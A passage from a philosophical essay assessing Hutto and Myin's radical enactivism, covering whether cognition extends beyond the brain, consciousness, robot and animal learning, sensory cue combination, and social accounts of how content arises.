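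They also appeal to Anthony Chemero's survey of 116 papers on how animals explore objects. In 52 of them, the researchers gave little or no information about the objects. In another 32, they used sets of objects that offered the animals different possibilities for action. This matters because animals explore an object differently if they can climb it, for instance. Hutto and colleagues take the survey as a reason to include the environment in explanations of cognition. But the survey does not show that the objects are part of the animals' cognition. Someone who locates cognition in the brain can also agree that researchers should describe the objects, since the objects affect what the animals do.

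Wheeler argues more generally that giving up content does not settle where cognition is. Hutto and Myin say that without content there are no "vehicles", the physical items that carry it, and so no vehicles to locate. Wheeler replies that he uses "vehicle" for whatever physically makes up a cognitive process. Even a process without content therefore has vehicles, which could be in the brain or spread more widely.

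Wheeler is right about this, and Hutto and colleagues strengthen his point by conceding that, without content, there is no obvious scientific way to determine what counts as cognitive. They use this against those who draw the boundary at the skull, but it equally removes one possible scientific basis for drawing it further out. They turn instead to everyday talk and, following Wittgenstein, treat seeing as a public activity with imprecise boundaries. They admit that such talk isn't designed to mark exactly where perceiving begins and ends. It may show that there is no sharp boundary at the skull, but it is weak evidence that the environment is a full partner.

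Froese accepts that basic minds are extensive but denies that body and environment are equal. The living body is more complex than its immediate surroundings, and people perceive the world from the point of view of their bodies, never the other way round. The body also produces and maintains itself, and without this there would be no individual to have surroundings. Hutto and Myin could grant all of this. Body and environment could both be parts of cognition while playing very different roles, just as a driver and a road are both essential to driving although only the driver steers. But Hutto and Myin would still have to explain why the point of view belongs to the body, and for that they need the account of organisms that Froese says is missing.

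### Consciousness

The Equal Partner Principle does not clearly cover the felt character of experience, which Hutto and Myin allow might depend on the brain alone. In chapter 8, they propose that it consists in activities, "perhaps only neural", that are associated with interactions with the environment (p. 169). Froese notes that other enactivists apply the Embodiment Thesis to experience as well. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), for example, Thompson and Cosmelli argue that consciousness requires a living body. Philosophers often imagine scientists keeping a conscious brain alive in a vat, but Thompson and Cosmelli reply that any vat capable of this would in effect be a substitute body. Their argument makes it doubtful that a brain could be conscious on its own, though a critic could still say that the body only sustains consciousness and is not part of it.

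Michael Roberts (2017) argues in *Phenomenological constraints* that Hutto and Myin's concession about the brain conflicts with their own reasoning. He observes that enactivists expect the physical process that makes up an experience to resemble the experience in structure. If seeing is experienced as an active exploration of things, the process should involve the body and those things. In his view, Hutto and Myin implicitly rely on this resemblance to make it credible that experiences are identical with physical processes, but they describe perceptual experience in a way that no process confined to the brain could match. He concludes that they must give up either the demand for resemblance or the concession.

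Hutto and Myin identify experience with physical activity, and this is central to their response to the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why any physical process should feel like something. They hold that experiences have true physical descriptions, although these descriptions do not capture everything about the experiences (p. 168). They do not expect anyone to deduce what an experience is like from its physical description. They also say that it is activities that feel a certain way, as when someone feels the softness of a sponge by squeezing it (p. 177).

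Matthen agrees that an account of experience has to look beyond the brain, since one cannot say much about how red looks without mentioning coloured surfaces. But he thinks Hutto and Myin make no progress on the hard problem. They quote Jesse Prinz's objection that it is no easier to see why brain states together with parts of the environment should feel a certain way than why brain states alone should (p. 156). Matthen says they simply assert that such combinations do. He adds that Chalmers has argued that there is a real gap between experience and physical facts because experience cannot be deduced from them. Hutto and Myin accept that the deduction is impossible but do not answer Chalmers's argument.

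Hutto and Myin could reply that if the feeling of softness just is the activity of squeezing, there is no need to explain how one produces the other. But this reply assumes the identity that Chalmers disputes. The way a sponge gives under the fingers may well explain why it feels soft rather than hard. However, a sleepwalker might squeeze the sponge in the same way and feel nothing, and Hutto and Myin do not say what would make the difference between the sleepwalker and someone who feels the softness.

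## Can the view explain learning, skilled behaviour and the origin of content?

Cognitive scientists will have little use for REC unless it can explain what animals and people do. In chapter 3, Hutto and Myin argue that interaction without content explains much of this behaviour. They rely heavily on robots that Rodney Brooks and Barbara Webb built in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Robots without maps

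Engineers traditionally expected a robot to cross a cluttered room by building a map and planning a route. Brooks's robot stores no map. Matthen's *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* describes how it works. The robot's sonar measures the distances to nearby objects once a second. One process halts the robot if anything is straight ahead. Another computes a force that pushes the robot away from objects and grows as they get closer. Hutto and Myin conclude that "continuous, temporally extended interactions" guide the robot, rather than knowledge stored inside it (p. 42).

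Webb's robot imitates female crickets, which find males by walking towards their song. Webb and Harrison explain in *Integrating sensorimotor systems in a robot model of cricket behavior* that a tube connects the cricket's two eardrums. Each eardrum therefore receives sound both directly and, slightly later, from the other ear. How strongly an eardrum vibrates depends on the direction of the sound, but only at about the pitch of cricket song. The robot copies this arrangement with two microphones and a circuit.

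Four simulated neurons control the robot's response to sound. The two auditory neurons receive signals from the left and right ears, and whichever fires first makes the robot turn towards its own side. A motor neuron responds only after several bursts of sound in succession, so the robot follows only songs with roughly the right rhythm. No separate part has to recognise the song before the robot can approach it. The robot could pick out one of two songs and track it, and when a song came from directly overhead it wandered about as real crickets do. Reeve et al. (2005) describe a later robot whose neural network copies known connections in the cricket.

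These robots show that fairly selective behaviour doesn't require a map or a stored description of the target. They show less about whole animals. Webb and Harrison point out that a cricket has about 100,000 times as many neurons as the model and also has to cross rough ground, feed and avoid predators.

Matthen objects that even Brooks's robot has states with content. Its sonar readings concern the locations of objects, and an engineer may not understand a piece of its code without knowing that it helps the robot avoid them. The point about the code is weak, because understanding a heart valve also requires knowing that it stops blood flowing backwards, and a valve is neither true nor false. The sonar readings are a better example, since a soft curtain may return a faint echo, and the robot may then register too great a distance and drive into it. The question is whether the reading is false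 or has merely failed to keep the robot out of trouble. The Hard Problem of Content already raised this question about signals with a function, and the absence of a stored map does not answer it.

### What an animal keeps when it learns

Brooks's robot doesn't learn, but even simple animals do. Matthen's example is the sea hare, a marine animal with about 20,000 neurons, whose conditioning Eric Kandel studied. The sea hare withdraws its gill when threatened. If a harmless touch regularly comes just before a shock, the animal starts to withdraw its gill more strongly at the touch. Matthen calls this lasting change "a stored representation of an environmental regularity".

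Defenders of REC accept the lasting change but deny that it represents anything. For Myin and van den Herik, learning changes what an organism is ready to do, and past interactions explain the change. A worn shoe fits its owner better because walking has moulded it to the foot, but it contains no description of the foot. The sea hare's nervous system could likewise prepare it for shocks without representing that shocks follow touches. Matthen agrees that an animal need not store what it learns explicitly, but thinks we can still assign content to the change. Myin and van den Herik would ask what this content adds, since the altered connections and the history that produced them already explain why the gill withdraws.

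Matthen's other example is harder for REC. A dog that has learned to expect food at five o'clock will sit by its bowl, pester its owner, whine and slobber if none arrives. Matthen argues that one learned association controls all these behaviours, which suggests a single inner representation rather than a separate change for each. But hunger also affects many behaviours at once without describing anything, so a shared cause need not have content. Still, hunger alone does not explain why the dog starts whining at five. Defenders of REC have to say that the dog has a state tuned to that time of day, which affects whatever else it is doing. This proposal is coherent, but Hutto and Myin's robots do not model it.

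Matthen also argues that an animal's systems must send one another messages. When a cricket is hungry, its feeding system becomes active and suppresses its mating system with a signal that he translates as "I am hungry; this is not the time to make whoopee!"

Webb and Harrison faced a small version of this problem when they gave the cricket robot a visual reflex. Many insects keep a straight course by turning to compensate when their whole field of view rotates. At first, they added the commands from the robot's ears to those from its eyes. But whenever the robot turned towards the sound, its view rotated and the visual reflex turned it back. They solved this by having each turn towards the sound briefly switch off the reflex. They then made the left motor run 20% faster than the right. Using sound alone, the robot reached the loudspeaker in only half of 12 trials, but with the visual reflex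 its path was about as direct as without the motor fault.

One system can thus suppress another by setting the strength of its signal to zero, with no message that needs translating. This undermines Matthen's general claim that such coordination demands representations. But Webb and Harrison also discuss another mechanism, in which an animal predicts how its own turn will change what it sees and subtracts the prediction from the actual signal. Such a prediction looks much more like something that could be inaccurate. They found suppression easier to build, but expect more varied behaviour to need more complex ways of combining systems.

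### Combining sight and touch

Matthen's strongest evidence for content in perception is an experiment that Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published in 2002. Four people judged the height of a raised ridge, which was 55 mm on average. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it through devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. This setup let Ernst and Banks make the ridge look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt, and make sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

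They first tested each sense alone, by asking which of two ridges was taller. The discrimination threshold was the difference in height at which people gave the right answer 84% of the time. For touch it was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For sight it was about 4% when the picture was clear and rose to about 20% at the highest level of noise. If people combine the senses in the statistically best way, they should take a weighted average of the seen and felt heights, giving sight the weight

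w = T_touch² / (T_sight² + T_touch²),

where each T is the threshold for that sense. Touch gets the remaining weight. With a clear picture, sight gets about 82% of the weight, so a ridge that looks 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high should seem about 57 mm high. At the highest noise level, the weight of sight falls to about 15%, and the same ridge should seem about 53 mm high. People's judgements came close to such predictions, even though the noise varied unpredictably from trial to trial and each ridge was present for only one second.

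Matthen thinks combining sight and touch to judge height requires content about height and about how reliable each sense is. The second requirement is doubtful, because Ernst and Banks suggest a mechanism that never calculates reliability. Suppose each neuron responds most to a particular height. A clear view then produces a sharp peak of activity, and a noisy view spreads the activity out. If the brain multiplies the pattern from sight by the pattern from touch, the result peaks closer to whichever pattern was sharper.

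The activity that peaks at 57 mm may still represent a height of 57 mm. Describing the process as a computation doesn't settle whether it does. *Making Too Many Enemies*, a paper on Hutto and Myin's criticism of computational theories, distinguishes semantic views, on which computation manipulates representations, from views such as Piccinini's, on which it need not. The word "best" is a bigger problem for REC, because Ernst and Banks mean that the combined estimate varies least around the true height. Hutto and Myin could reply that the participants were answering a question about which ridge was taller, and could answer wrongly. On REC, answering a question is an activity with content, so the standard of accuracy might apply only to the answers. But Ernst and Banks explain the answers by estimates that each sense makes beforehand. Hutto and Myin need to show that this explanation works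 equally well if the estimates are only patterns of activity that covary with height.

### What neuroscientists mean by "representation"

The philosopher Matteo Colombo defended neural representations with evidence about how people comply with social norms, arguing that such representations explain central cases in a way that nothing else does. Hutto and Myin (2014), in *Neural representations not needed*, replied that his argument gives no reason to accept them. They also object to rescuing neural representations by weakening what "content" means, arguing that representations with non-standard content, or with none, would be unfit for the job or representations in name only. Colombo answered by clarifying the kind of representation he had in mind.

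A survey by the philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery suggests that many scientists already use the word "representation" in a weak sense. Researchers read short descriptions of experiments in which brain activity responds to a stimulus, then said how they would describe the activity. About 800 philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and other cognitive scientists responded, according to a podcast transcript from The Transmitter (2025). In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery describe neuroscientists and psychologists as "unwilling to assign misrepresentation" to brain activity. *Reply to Inês Hipólito* discusses their finding that these researchers also seem uncertain about which brain activity involves representation at all.

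If brain activity can never misrepresent, it has no truth conditions, and neuroscientists who say that a cell "represents" a line may mean only that it responds to lines. This supports Hutto and Myin's suspicion that "representation" often just means covariance. It also makes REC less revolutionary, since those neuroscientists could accept REC without changing their theories. However, the survey records how researchers use words, and a theory such as Ernst and Banks's might need estimates that can be accurate or inaccurate, whatever researchers call them.

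### Is language a special case?

Hutto and Myin accept that people make true and false statements, so REC also has to explain how content arises. Miłkowski accuses them of a double standard. Covariance does not give an English sentence truth conditions any more than it gives them to a brain state, so the Hard Problem should be as hard for language as for minds. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages but insisted that his definition did not work for natural ones. It is easy to state truth conditions for simple sentences: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. But scientists who study early vision can also state accuracy conditions for simple perceptual states.

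Miłkowski concludes that Hutto and Myin must either accept mental representations or deny that even sentences are true or false. The second option would be self-defeating, because nobody could then put it forward as true. Some enactivists have nevertheless moved towards it. Harvey argued in 2015 that radical enactivism is incompatible with representational theories of language, and van den Herik, before working with Myin, defended a "really radical" enactivism in a master's thesis.

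Hutto and Myin answer that the Hard Problem is impossibly hard only for theories with too few resources. They argue that covariance, structural similarity and biological function are not enough to explain content, but that their own account can also use anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences of social life. They call this approach "relaxed" naturalism because it does not require philosophers to reduce everything to one basic science.

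This answers the charge of simple inconsistency, since a problem can be insoluble with some tools and soluble with others. But anthropologists describe people as asserting things and correcting one another, and these descriptions already attribute content. If Hutto and Myin may use them, a representationalist can ask why vision scientists' descriptions of perceptual states as accurate or inaccurate should not count as well. If neither anthropologists nor vision scientists may take content for granted, Hutto and Myin have to explain how assertion and correction arose among creatures that had no content to assert.

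According to an old argument, social practices can't explain the origin of content because they presuppose it. Taking part in them requires cognition, cognition is directed at things, and directedness requires content. Hutto and Myin avoid this circle by rejecting the last premise. They hold that creatures with basic minds can attend to one another, imitate one another and act together because their activities have targets without having content. This makes a social explanation of content possible but doesn't yet provide one.

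### Truth-telling practices

In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin propose that content arises when people begin to engage in truth-telling practices. Myin and van den Herik develop the idea by asking what such practices involve beyond communication. People can talk about their own talk, whereas vervet monkeys never question one another's alarm calls. Adults teach children not to lie, to explain what they mean and to tell an elm from a beech. If a child says that the cat is on the mat when the cat is beside it, someone corrects the child, even if nothing practical depends on where the cat is. Children thus learn that a statement can be wrong even when it serves the speaker's purposes.

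This ability can change how people use older ones. An animal can only relive a dog's attack, but a person with the same kind of memory can also say that the dog rushed out last Friday, during a walk after dinner, and ask whether it was really the neighbour's dog. On Myin and van den Herik's account, reliving the scene has become interwoven with telling a story about it, and the person's claims about last Friday are true or false.

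It is less clear how a memory without content can help the person answer that question. Suppose they relive the scene, notice that the dog had a white ear, and conclude that it was not the neighbour's. Hutto and Myin could compare the person to a forester who judges a tree's age from rings that represent nothing. But the forester had to learn how rings correlate with age, whereas the person seems simply to remember that the ear was white. If the ear was brown, the memory itself seems wrong, not just the conclusion.

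Martin Weichold raised a related worry, which Myin and van den Herik call the interface problem. When a woman walks to the theatre, her walking seems to be the work of a basic mind, constantly adjusting to the pavement, but her intention to go to the theatre, which has content, also guides it. REC apparently has to explain how two such different minds control a single action. Carl Sachs makes a similar point in a comment on Hutto and Myin's post. A person who sees that a tomato is red does not seem to be alternating between two activities, as competitors in chessboxing alternate between chess and boxing.

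Myin and van den Herik reply that there are not two minds to connect. Someone who writes "5" in answer to "3 + 2" does not first do arithmetic and then send the result to a separate system that moves the hand. Through years of practice, the ability to make marks has become an ability to do sums, and writing the figure is giving the answer. Similarly, the woman's walk is intentional because she did things such as buy a ticket, mark the date in her calendar or ask a friend to come, so no inner intention has to steer her legs.

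This reply deals well with the picture of two minds in one body, but it explains less about what guides the woman on her way to the theatre. If she marked the wrong date, she will go on the wrong evening, so what she did last week must have left something in her that affects where she goes tonight. Myin and van den Herik accept that her body and brain will probably reflect her history, but they deny that this is an intention. This is the same dispute as the one about the sea hare, except that the change in the woman has to carry over the particular date she wrote down.

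### A difference in kind

Some critics think REC separates people too sharply from other animals. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, who shares much of its outlook, asks why a gradual natural process should produce a difference in kind. She also thinks animals can represent things falsely, and gives the example of small male crickets whose courtship calls make them sound larger than they are.

Myin and van den Herik answer that gradual change can produce something new in kind. Builders can use the same stone and similar techniques for a cottage and a cathedral, but a cathedral makes possible activities that a cottage does not. Hutto and Myin call such a development "kinky", because a line with a kink changes direction without a gap. The crickets' calls may be specific to large males without having the content that the caller is large. Myin and van den Herik also point out that only people build up knowledge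 over generations and have libraries and calculating machines.

Such achievements show that human cognition differs greatly from that of other animals, but they do not show that the difference lies in having content. Jerry Fodor, whom Myin and van den Herik quote, also thought that probably only people can adopt policies towards their own thoughts. For Fodor, though, those thoughts already had content, which people had become able to examine. We should expect libraries on his view as much as on REC.

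In REC's account, biological functions enable creatures to recognise one another and conform to what others do, which helps them join practices that involve content. Heras-Escribano's *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content* (2025) accepts the aim of a social explanation but objects that REC doesn't explain these mechanisms in detail and assumes, rather than shows, that creatures can get from having targets to making claims. The objection is fair, because creatures can conform to what others do without treating any departure as a mistake, as birds in a flock do when they match one another's turns.

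Heras-Escribano proposes to fill the gap with ecological psychology, which studies how animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do, and with a non-descriptive view of social norms. On this view, adults who tell a child that a word is wrong are guiding what the child does, not describing a further fact about the child. Ecological psychology also gives REC experimental support it has lacked. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality*, which offers an ecological account of how contentless directedness arises, cites decades of experiments on human perceptual learning.

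This could explain how people began to correct one another before anyone could make a true or false statement. It would still have to explain why someone who doubts that the cat is on the mat looks at the mat instead of asking what everyone else says.
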